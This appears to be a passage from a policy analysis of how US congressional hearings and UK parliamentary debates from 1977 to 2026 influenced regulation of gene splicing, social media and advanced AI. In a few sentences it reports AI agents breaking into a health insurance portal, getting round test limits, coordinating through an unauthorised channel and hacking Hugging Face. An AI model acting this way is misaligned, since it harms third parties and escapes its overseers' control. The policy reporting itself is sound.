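As hopes for a law faded, senators asked the executive branch to use powers it already had. After a Senate subcommittee held hearings in November 1977, Health Secretary Joseph Califano wrote to its chairman, Adlai Stevenson, that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could require any firm seeking approval for a gene-spliced product to certify that it had followed the NIH guidelines. In May 1978 Robinson (1978), a Senate staff member, sent a page of this letter to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. She told him that several senators were about to write to Califano's department, and that she had included the FDA's power at Lederberg's suggestion.

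Six senators, including Kennedy and Stevenson, wrote to Califano on 1 June, acknowledging that a law would probably not pass and asking him to use existing authority to address the gaps. In December he directed the FDA to do what his own letter had described, and the agency gave notice that it would propose such rules.

The sequence is good evidence that the hearings affected what the department did. Stevenson's subcommittee got the department's legal position in writing, and six senators asked Secretary Califano to act on it. His department had already told the senators about the power, so they did not give him the idea. But he had said in the same letter that a scheme covering all such research needed the support of Congress, and the senators' request provided some. Fredrickson's history credits Califano and does not mention the senators' letter.

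The NIH revised the guidelines in the same month, but Congress deserves less credit for that. The main change relaxed the safety precautions, which the NIH's committee had begun to reconsider for scientific reasons in January 1977, before most of the hearings. But Califano also added rules to involve the public. A fifth of each local safety committee had to have no connection with the laboratory's institution, and the national committee gained 14 members, some of them from law and public policy. He had taken over the power to appoint the national committee on 30 June, four weeks after the senators wrote. However, his staff had been interested in the procedures for some time, and environmental campaigners were pressing for the same changes.

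It is unclear whether the threat of a law made companies comply. By 1982, according to Johnson, most had decided to follow the guidelines, and the Office of Technology Assessment had found no evidence that any company had broken them. That is weak evidence of compliance, because the NIH had no authority over companies and so had little means of detecting violations. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* instead credits the FDA and other agencies with compelling private laboratories to comply. The earlier accounts are more convincing, since both treat compliance as voluntary two or three years after the FDA announced its plan.

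Companies had hesitated in June 1976 and complied later, so the threatened law of 1977 may have persuaded some. Drug firms also needed the FDA's approval for their products, whether or not Congress acted, and any firm could expect lawsuits if something escaped. If the threat had been the only reason to comply, companies should have slackened once the bills died, but by then complying had become much easier. In July 1981 the NIH exempted research on the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of all studies. The threat of legislation and the burden of complying shrank over the same few years, so it is impossible to tell from the record which mattered more.

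### Mark Zuckerberg and the price of an apology

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, testified to the Senate on 10 April 2018 and to the House the next day. Three weeks earlier, newspapers had broken the Cambridge Analytica story about Facebook users' data.

Facebook made its concessions before Zuckerberg testified. On 4 April it restricted the data that outside apps could collect. On 6 April it announced that anyone who bought advertisements on political issues would have to prove their identity, and Zuckerberg endorsed a bill that would have required something similar. The timing suggests that Facebook acted in anticipation of the hearings. But press coverage alone might have prompted the first change, and Facebook had already promised checks on election advertisers in October 2017, shortly before an earlier round of hearings.

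The Senate session is remembered for a question from Orrin Hatch, who asked how Facebook could stay in business if its users didn't pay. "Senator, we run ads," Zuckerberg replied. Hatch may well have known the answer, but the exchange became a symbol of how little members understood. Facebook's share price rose 4.5% that day. Investors had presumably feared a worse performance or a tougher Senate, and after the hearing they seem to have thought a damaging law less likely.

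The Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, a far heavier penalty than members of Congress could impose. But the commission had confirmed its investigation two weeks before Zuckerberg testified, and its case relied on a settlement Facebook had signed in 2012. Congress has still not passed a general privacy law.

### Instagram's pause

Facebook's plan for a version of Instagram for children aged 10 to 12 is a better test of whether companies anticipate hearings. The press reported the plan in March 2021. In May the attorneys general of 44 states and territories asked Facebook to drop it, but the company carried on. On 14 September the Wall Street Journal published Facebook's internal finding that Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, who led the consumer protection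 subcommittee, promised to investigate. Instagram paused the project on 27 September. Three days later the subcommittee questioned Facebook's head of safety.

The pause came 13 days after the story and three days before the hearing, which was itself a response to the story, so either could have caused it. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said the company wanted time to consult parents, experts and policymakers, and that he still thought the idea was right, which is consistent with either cause.

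Another story in the same series allows a rough comparison. On 13 September the Journal had reported that Facebook exempted many celebrities and politicians from its ordinary rules. The senators did not make this the subject of the hearing, and Facebook referred it to its Oversight Board, a panel that it funds, which took until December 2022 to report. By contrast, Facebook made a decision within a fortnight on the subject that was about to face a hearing. But pausing an unreleased product is much easier than changing a system already in use, and children attract more sympathy than celebrities. At most, the hearing probably hastened the pause. Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, had still not released the children's version when it introduced restricted accounts for teenagers in September 2024.

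On 5 October 2021 the subcommittee heard Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who had copied the documents. Newspapers had already reported much of what she said, but she could explain how the company chose what to show people and answer senators' questions about what its research meant. Members are criticised for knowing less than the companies they question. A former employee with documents can remedy this in one hearing, but committees cannot count on finding one.

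Companies then began regularly announcing changes just before congressional hearings and votes. On 7 December 2021, the day before Mosseri testified, Instagram released a feature that prompts teenagers to take a break. In January 2024, Meta limited who could send messages to children under 16, six days before Zuckerberg and four other chief executives appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee. Meta introduced restricted accounts for teenagers the day before a House committee voted on a child safety bill.

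Some of these features were in development long before the committee scheduled the hearing, so the hearing may have changed only when companies announced them. A researcher with access to company records could check by comparing the release dates planned before and after the committee sent its invitation. If engineers had been due to finish in June and managers told them to finish by January, the hearing brought the protection forward by five months. If the feature had been ready since October, the hearing did not improve children's safety and may even have delayed the protection.

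At the January 2024 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley pressed Zuckerberg to apologise to the parents of children harmed online. Zuckerberg stood, turned to face them and said he was sorry for what they had been through. Many news reports led with the apology, but it did not oblige his company to do anything.

### The bill that came out of the hearings

The hearings clearly affected what Congress tried to pass. In February 2022, within five months of questioning Instagram and Haugen, Senators Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give platforms a duty of care towards children. They presented the bill as a result of their hearings. The evidence that the hearings led to the bill is stronger than the evidence that they led to any of the companies' changes, but the senators controlled only the bill's drafting.

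The Senate passed a version of the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, six months after the hearing with the company chiefs, but House leaders did not bring it to a vote. In June 2026 the House passed its own package, without the duty of care, by 267 to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Blumenthal had already called the revised House bill "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, 2026, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*). On 5 August a Senate committee unanimously approved his version (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The committee advanced three other child safety proposals that day, and several senators had dismissed the House package as "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). On 17 November, more than five years after Haugen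 testified, senators still hoped to attach the bill to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

Congress has passed narrower laws. A May 2024 law requires platforms to report more kinds of crime against children, but the Senate had approved it the month before the January hearing. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Both laws require companies to take specific action on material that almost nobody defends. The duty of care would cover how companies design their products, and neither the companies nor the House has accepted it.

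Meta has also faced pressure from the courts. In August 2026, Blackburn's office highlighted what it described as a $17.1 billion social media settlement by the company, according to Newsroom America. Even a much smaller settlement would give Meta a stronger reason to redesign a product than another committee hearing would.

### AI: what Sam Altman asked for

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after the company released ChatGPT. Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, opened it with a recording of an AI imitation of his voice reading a statement that ChatGPT had written. Altman asked for a federal agency to license the most capable AI models, as well as safety standards and independent audits.

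Company chiefs rarely ask for regulation, and some senators remarked on Altman's request. He risked little by making it, since no licensing bill was close to passing and his testimony did not commit him to supporting one later. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he said that requiring government approval before a company could release a powerful model would be "disastrous". The administration had changed since 2023 and competition from Chinese companies had grown, so he may have changed his mind. Either way, a senator who had relied on the 2023 testimony as a guide to what companies would accept would have been wrong two years later.

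The first visible results came from the White House. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to President Biden, such as having outside experts test their models before release. That process had begun before the hearing, as the vice-president had met the heads of four of the companies on 4 May, 12 days earlier. In October Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report safety tests of their largest models. He used a law from 1950, so he did not need Congress. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. Blumenthal and Hawley published a plan for a licensing agency in September 2023, but Congress did not adopt it.

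### Behind closed doors

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer thought ordinary hearings were too slow and shallow for AI. Between September and December 2023, he and three colleagues held nine private "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 executives, researchers, union leaders and campaigners. At the first forum, senators listened to Altman, Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and others for most of a day and could ask questions only in writing. Elizabeth Warren objected that the session was closed to the public and the press.

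A private meeting may produce franker answers, since nobody is performing for the cameras. Park's finding that members grandstand when they lack the power to legislate gives some support to Schumer's view. But without a transcript, campaigners cannot quote a promise back to the person who made it, and absent senators cannot check what a witness claimed.

The four senators published a roadmap in May 2024. They proposed that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence, and left most questions of regulation to the committees. Congress did not provide the money. A House task force with 12 members from each party made 89 recommendations in December 2024. It advised Congress to regulate step by step, using existing agencies where possible, and to study how federal law might override state laws on AI.

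The House soon went much further than its task force had advised, passing a budget bill in May 2025 with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That margin overstates the opposition, because many senators who had been willing to accept a moratorium voted to remove it once it was sure to lose. Forty attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also opposed it.

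Blackburn moved the decisive amendment against the moratorium on state AI laws. She had agreed to a five-year compromise and then abandoned it, saying that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed measures such as the Kids Online Safety Act. She had spent four years questioning social media companies at hearings and trying to pass a bill, and she did not trust Congress to protect children if the states could not. Other senators had their own reasons to oppose the moratorium, and it might have failed without her. But the hearings on Instagram probably did as much to preserve state AI laws as any hearing on AI.

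### Chatbots and chips

On 16 September 2025, parents whose children had died after long conversations with AI chatbots testified to a Senate subcommittee. Hours earlier, OpenAI had announced that it was building a system to estimate users' ages and would restrict what ChatGPT says to teenagers. The parents of one boy had sued the company three weeks before the hearing, and on 11 September the Federal Trade Commission had ordered seven companies to hand over information about chatbots and children. OpenAI probably chose that day because of the hearing, but the lawsuit is the more likely reason for the change itself.

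On 28 October Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for children. The next day Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, announced that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with them. The company also faced several lawsuits and could hardly have designed the policy overnight. Still, it gave up a large part of what it offered younger users, a bigger concession than the features companies usually announce before a hearing. Chatbots were among the subjects of the four proposals that cleared the Senate committee in August 2026.

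The most prominent AI hearing of 2026 was about the chips that run AI models. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips to China. On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he had not acknowledged this before. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting chips.

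The government learned little from Huang's admission, because prosecutors had been charging people with smuggling Nvidia's chips for some time. But Nvidia can no longer oppose stricter controls by questioning whether smuggling happens, and any senator can quote Huang's words back to the company. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) also offered evidence of reform: a new chief compliance officer, a new vice-president for global intelligence, a board committee on export controls and software to help detect smuggling. It is unclear how much of this the committee members had caused. Nvidia had described software for monitoring its chips in December 2025, a year before the hearing but seven months after senators introduced a bill that would require chips to report their location. The bill is therefore a more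 plausible cause of the software than the hearing is.

Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is a stronger explanation for the new posts and the board committee than pressure from Congress. He had just returned to his job after a brief absence, following press reports about the relationship. According to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, American intelligence officials reportedly suspect the former executive of connections to Chinese intelligence. Huang testified that he had never given her confidential information. The suspicions and press reports gave the board strong reason to tighten its controls even without a hearing.

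The committee kept up the pressure by authorising a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. One senator also called for subpoenas for Nvidia's board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Lutnick's department enforces the export controls, so his testimony could matter more than Huang's.

### Whether the 2026 commitments owe anything to Congress

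On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

The content partly matches Altman's 2023 recommendation of independent audits to the Senate, but that was more than three years earlier, and an Illinois law is a much closer source. Passed in July 2026, it was the first state law to require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A company that must hire an auditor in 2028 gives up little by promising to hire one in 2026. It may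 also hope that a national arrangement will strengthen the case for overriding state laws. AI agents had also caused embarrassment, as when the Australian government learned in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a public health insurance portal in June.

Congress therefore most likely contributed to the accord through its July 2025 vote against the moratorium. If the moratorium had survived, Illinois probably could not have enforced such a law, and the companies would have had less reason to volunteer. The hearings may have made the officials who negotiated the accord familiar with the idea of audits. An early draft of the accord that cited the Illinois law, or a senator's bill, as the model for the clause on auditors would settle the question.

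### What each hearing produced

| Hearings | New information for members | Company action | Agency action | Federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1975–78 | Written legal positions from the health department | Voluntary compliance, perhaps partly from fear of a law | Agencies adopted the guidelines; the FDA planned to extend them | None |
| Zuckerberg, 2018 | Little | Limits on data and checks on advertisers, just before he testified | A fine, from an investigation already under way | None |
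| Instagram and Haugen, 2021 | Internal research and an insider to explain it | Children's version paused, probably sooner because of the hearing | No clear effect | A bill, still not law in November 2026 |
| Company chiefs, January 2024 | Little | Limits on messages to children, just before the hearing | No clear effect | Perhaps some help to the Senate's vote that July |
| Altman, 2023 | A company's request for licensing, later withdrawn | No clear effect | No clear effect; the White House had already begun | None |
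| Chatbots, 2025 | Parents' testimony | Age checks announced the same day, probably because of a lawsuit | An inquiry already under way | Bills in progress |
| Huang, December 2026 | An admission that smuggling happens | Reforms announced in testimony, mostly with other causes | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

The most common result of these hearings was that companies changed their practices. Nearly all of these changes came before the witness testified, so sceptics who look for change after a hearing will miss them. The changes were also cheap for the companies, which fits the conditional view's account of a small threat. When the threatened law would have cost a great deal, as with the duty of care, companies and their allies fought the bill.

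Gene splicing is the only case in which agencies clearly acted because senators asked them to. The senators asked officials in writing to use powers they already had for a purpose the officials shared. Members of Congress who question AI companies have mostly asked the companies for promises and urged each other to pass a law. In 1977, Stevenson asked the health department which of its existing powers covered gene splicing. A committee could ask an agency the same question about AI companies and then ask it to use those powers.

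## Advanced AI at Westminster, 2018 to 2026

The American health department had some powers that covered gene splicing and could tell senators which ones. The British government has few, if any, such powers over the most capable AI models. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests these models for dangerous abilities, cannot legally require a company to hand one over. MPs and peers have asked for that power, and for a law on AI more generally, in debates, hearings and reports. No government has introduced such a law. But on 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, described the dangers much as backbenchers had, and set out four principles for keeping AI under control. The Commons business committee had published a report on the same subject 12 days earlier, and a member of Burnham's audience soon pointed out the similarities.

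### The first requests

In April 2018 a Lords committee on AI, chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones, advised against a general AI law for the time being because it thought existing regulators could deal with AI in their own fields. It also suggested five principles for a code of ethics, including that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt or deceive people. Five years later the Conservative government published a white paper with five principles of its own, which existing regulators would apply without any new legal duty. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Ministers said they were building on principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had agreed in 2019, and a government that did not want to legislate would probably have held off without the committee's advice.

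ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The following August, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), in which it urged ministers to put a tightly focused AI bill in that autumn's King's Speech, the list of laws the government plans for the coming session. The speech contained no such bill. The government instead hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park and founded what was then called the AI Safety Institute, which tests models with the companies' consent.

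The committee asked for less in its final report of May 2024. According to Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, it now thought that working through existing regulators was right and that the next government should be ready to legislate. Computer Weekly reported that the committee was also worried by press reports that the institute could not get access to some developers' models. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee took a different view that year. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, it concluded that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, so a minister who preferred to wait could cite a committee in support.

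Labour's June 2024 manifesto went further than the Commons committee had asked, promising binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In its first King's Speech, the new government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. The committee deserves little credit for this, because Labour's technology spokesman had called for statutory rules months earlier. The legislation did not appear, and by late 2025 MPs who wanted an AI bill were asking ministers to keep their promise.

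### The line that ministers held

When a peer asked about the promised AI law on 17 November 2025, the minister replied that the government did not speculate on legislation ahead of future sessions and could not confirm when a bill would come, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). Kanishka Narayan gave the same answer three weeks later in Iqbal Mohamed's Westminster Hall debate on AI safety, so he was repeating a settled government answer.

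In that debate, Mohamed complained that the institute depended on companies' good will. Anneliese Dodds, a former Labour minister, wanted the law to require tests of the most capable models before release. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the science committee, told MPs that the technology secretary had promised her committee a week earlier to legislate where needed, but had not committed to an AI bill. Narayan replied that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025). Under this approach, the medicines regulator oversees AI in hospitals and the financial regulator AI in banks, but nobody regulates the company that makes the underlying model.

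Ministers did act on one concern that MPs raised that afternoon, that some chatbots appeared to fall outside the Online Safety Act. In May 2026 Narayan told the Commons that the government had taken powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to apply rules on illegal content to unregulated chatbots (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026). The debate probably did not cause this, because the technology secretary had announced the week before it that she was looking at chatbots. She also had a convenient bill already going through Parliament, while Dodds and Mohamed had none for the tests and access they wanted.

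Peers then held a short debate on the risks of AI on 8 January 2026. Replying for the government, Lord Leong acknowledged that the head of MI5, the domestic security service, had made advanced AI a matter of national security (Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026)). On 26 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour former minister, asked about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in every field. The government answered that people still disagreed about how to define it and whether anyone could achieve it, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

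Three days later, Hunt used an hour-long debate to ask what plans the government had for an international moratorium on developing superintelligence. ControlAI, which campaigns for a moratorium, helped him prepare, as a similar group, PauseAI, had helped Mohamed. Hunt argued that rival powers had agreed nuclear treaties in the 1980s and a chemical weapons convention in the 1990s, in times at least as hostile as the present. He also implied that lawmakers can set a limit before anyone is able to break it, using an example from the Conservative peer Baroness Harding. The Warnock committee on fertility treatment had proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos when nobody could keep one alive for more than two days.

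The other peers disagreed about the moratorium, according to the transcript from Parallel Parliament (2026). A Liberal Democrat and a bishop supported it. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative former security minister, thought it highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer who sits with no party, thought it unenforceable. Neville-Jones instead wanted the law to require companies to report what they were doing and submit to audits. Tarassenko asked the government to consult on giving the institute a legal footing and compelling companies to open their models for testing.

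Peers who disagreed about the ban agreed that voluntary arrangements were not enough, and a minister listening for information could have learned from this. Baroness Lloyd of Effra did not take up the point. She described point-of-use regulation, said she could not speculate on further legislation, and told peers that the institute's work with the companies was the best way to proceed (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)). Like Narayan in December, she mentioned that the institute had tested more than 30 models.

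On 4 June the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond led a debate on a cross-sector AI bill, in which the government heard that waiting to see had produced "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Asked about AI legislation on 16 July, ministers pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill" meant to make regulation help the economy (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). After eight months of debates and questions in both Houses, the government's position had barely changed, as sceptics would have predicted.

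### The summer's incidents

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and on 20 July he made Narayan a minister of state who attends Cabinet. In the same month, several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) got round the limits on a test, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

Onwurah wrote to Narayan about this on 4 September. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what companies had to report after such incidents, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough or the government was considering statutory requirements. She asked for a reply by 18 September.

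On Monday 7 September Narayan made a written statement to Parliament. Onwurah's letter cannot have prompted it, because officials in several departments could not have drafted and agreed a long statement in one weekend. Ministers may well have expected such a letter, but the incidents had been in the news for weeks and would have called for a statement anyway.

Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) covers incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. In one, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through an unintended channel. Narayan wrote that all the incidents arose in testing or development and that existing good practice would almost certainly have prevented them. He listed funding for AI security, including £115 million for programmes on biological risks and on responding to incidents involving agents. He also promised to consider whether a forthcoming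 code of practice on cyber security should cover autonomous systems in more detail. He did not answer Onwurah's question about voluntary commitments or mention an AI bill.

A week later, on 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Its 20 recommendations would require developers, as well as the organisations that use their systems, to check for harm to people's rights, and would ban AI that infers emotions (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, so its report is only partly relevant to the most capable models. It hoped that Narayan's promotion would help, because he had given evidence to it in February and kept the same policy area.

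The government had two months to reply, until 14 November, but had published no response by the start of December. Other departments often reply late too. The delay might also mean that ministers were still arguing about what to say, which would be a better sign for the committee than a prompt refusal.

The human rights committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, was also promoting a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. In mid-September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support it, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The signatories alone were unlikely to defeat the government in the Commons. Some were peers, who cannot vote there, and Labour won a majority of 174 at the 2024 election, so nearly 90 of its own MPs would have to rebel.

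Narayan's next letter was slightly more open. On 23 September he told Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). But five days later another minister, Lord Wood of Anfield, answered a written question about superintelligence by repeating that existing regulators deal with most AI systems at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The incidents, the letters and the human rights report had not yet changed the government's standard answer.

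### Ten gaps

Byrne's committee began its hearings on 13 October with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who explained why they had left over safety. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded to this evidence, and the institute and senior officials appeared last. This order addressed the sceptics' complaint that MPs know less than their witnesses, because the companies had to answer former employees of two of them. The committee also planned to compare the evidence with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

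Its members agreed a report four weeks later, which is fast for a select committee, and published it on 18 November. Seven of the 11 members were Labour MPs. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute but argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute sees a model before release, that companies disclose incidents, or that anybody acts when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee identifies ten gaps in the British framework and recommends ways to fill them.

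The committee also admits a difficulty with its proposals, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside the reach of British law. Chinese companies in particular publish model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which nobody can recall once other people have copied them. The committee therefore wants a global convention as well as domestic law, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure the convention during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies.

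The next day Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had taken part in Mohamed's debate, opened a backbench debate in the main chamber. It was the first there on regulating advanced AI, according to Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, had expected Lake to make the same case on 26 October, but the description of the November debate as the first suggests that this did not happen. Lake planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems, limits on developing AI that could run out of control, and British leadership through the G20. Burnham had said in September that AI would be at the top of his G20 agenda, so the government already intended to provide that leadership, and the binding rules were the harder request.

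### Four principles

Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee of select committee chairs on 30 November, where Byrne asked him about companies that use AI to improve AI without close human involvement. Burnham replied by reading from a letter the institute had sent him the day before. Its staff believed, with much uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also told him that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

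He then set out four principles, which appear in full in the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), published that evening. People must control AI at every level, so that they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, possibly from inside the laboratories. Finally, AI must be a force for good, which for Burnham included keeping powerful models away from bad actors.

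Byrne told him that these echoed much of the committee's report. The table compares them with its ten gaps.

| Gap the committee identified | Closest part of Burnham's principles | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | None | Missing |
| Legal powers to obtain models | None; the institute offers to evaluate models for companies | Missing |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Independent experts check how developers manage risks | Close |
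| Controls on internal use, training and containment | People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | Partial: an aim without rules |
| Safety evidence before release | Developers are open about what they know | Partial: no duty to show anything before release |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Developers report incidents quickly | Close, but nothing makes it mandatory |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | None | Missing |
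| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Powerful models stay out of the hands of bad actors | Partial: no rule on publishing weights |
| Liability and redress | None | Missing |
| Protection for whistleblowers | None | Missing |

Two of the ten match closely, three match in part and five are missing. The committee wanted the government to be able to halt a deployment even if the company objected, and Burnham offered nothing on this. Burnham's word "intervene" could be read as implying such a power, but it also covers an engineer shutting down a misbehaving agent.

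The five missing items would all need legislation, or would at least expose a company to legal consequences it does not now face. The two close matches are things companies can do voluntarily, and some already do. As an example of the weakness of leaving this to companies, Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A voluntary principle of transparency would still allow Anthropic to do this.

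The principles are separate from the government's reply to the committee, which is due on 18 January 2027. Burnham presented them as the start of a conversation with other countries, so the list had to be short and general, but he did not promise to put any of them into British law. The Prime Minister's Office wrote in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the government will pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Narayan had already cited in September. The bill requires operators of essential services, data centres and IT providers to improve their defences and report serious attacks within 24 hours. These duties fall on organisations that might be attacked, and do not address a laboratory whose agents attack somebody else. The government also promised to amend the bill, but only to commit itself to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services.

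### What ministers said a year apart

Burnham's account of the danger differs sharply from the answers given the previous winter. In December 2025 Narayan talked mostly about growth, existing regulators and harms that people were already suffering. In January 2026 the official view was that superintelligence might not be achievable. In November 2026 Burnham said the world was approaching a tipping point at which AI could build itself without human control. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI and chaired it himself.

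The proposed target of regulation has also shifted, from the use of AI to its developers. The danger Burnham described would arise inside a laboratory, before a British regulator had any product to examine, so point-of-use regulation cannot deal with it. By asking for independent checks on developers, he accepted in principle Dodds and Tarassenko's argument that somebody has to examine the models themselves.

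The means have changed much less. There was no AI bill in December 2025 or in November 2026. The institute still tests models with companies' consent. Narayan had relied on work with allies through the G7, the OECD and the United Nations. Burnham has added the G20, where he hopes to reach an agreement called the "Manchester Compact" in 2027. His government's Budget did provide another £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence.

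MPs nevertheless have a clearer statement to quote than Narayan's vague promise on chatbots a year earlier. Burnham said in public that independent experts should be able to check whether developers manage their risks, and No 10 published his *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026) the same evening. If no expert has such access when the Liaison Committee next questions him, a member can quote that statement to him.

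### Where the principles came from

Byrne introduced his transcript by writing that his committee's report had set out many of the principles the prime minister "picked up". But when Byrne asked Burnham about his talks with the laboratories, Burnham said the intervention had come from those conversations, the AI Security Institute and other leaders. He did not mention the report in this explanation, although its main sponsor was present. He credited Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who founded the institute. In 2007, by contrast, the health department named a committee's inquiry as a reason for changing its position on hybrid embryos.

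The timing supports Burnham's version. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November, and the institute's letter is dated Sunday. At 3.14pm on Monday No 10 published an account that already listed the principles, the Cabinet committee and the G20 plan, so officials had drafted these before Byrne asked his question. They could have read Byrne's report, which had been out for 12 days, but its proposals on transparency and independent checks were not distinctive, because many others were proposing the same things.

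OpenAI was one of them. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper released by late October, it asked governments for common rules on transparency and for public institutions able to evaluate models and support independent assessments. Six companies had also agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors. Burnham told MPs that even people in the laboratories were worried about the speed of progress and had said that somebody needed to intervene. The laboratories are therefore a plausible source of the two principles that match the committee's gaps most closely. They also had an obvious interest in a short list, and their representatives are unlikely to ask a prime minister for stricter liability.

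The summer's incidents explain the statement of 7 September, which is almost entirely about them, better than they explain November's announcement. Narayan had treated the incidents as failures of ordinary security, and three weeks after his statement the government was still giving its old answer. But they probably made it easier to ask developers to report incidents, as did a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, the week before the hearing. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted that attack.

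The institute's letter best explains the change of tone. Burnham's most alarming claim, that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that this is speeding them up, comes almost word for word from the letter. Ministers' earlier answers had contained nothing like it. The letter arrived too late to have inspired a plan for a Cabinet committee and an international agreement. More likely, the institute had been advising him for some time and wrote down its conclusions so that he could publish them. Burnham said he had taken considerable advice before speaking.

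The G20 presidency explains the form of the announcement. Burnham had committed in September to putting AI first on the agenda, and Britain was about to take over the presidency at a meeting in Miami. He needed something other governments could discuss there, and four broad principles suit that purpose much better than a British bill. The change of prime minister also matters, because Burnham had no record of his own on AI to defend. But that change can't be the whole explanation, since his government kept the previous position for its first two months.

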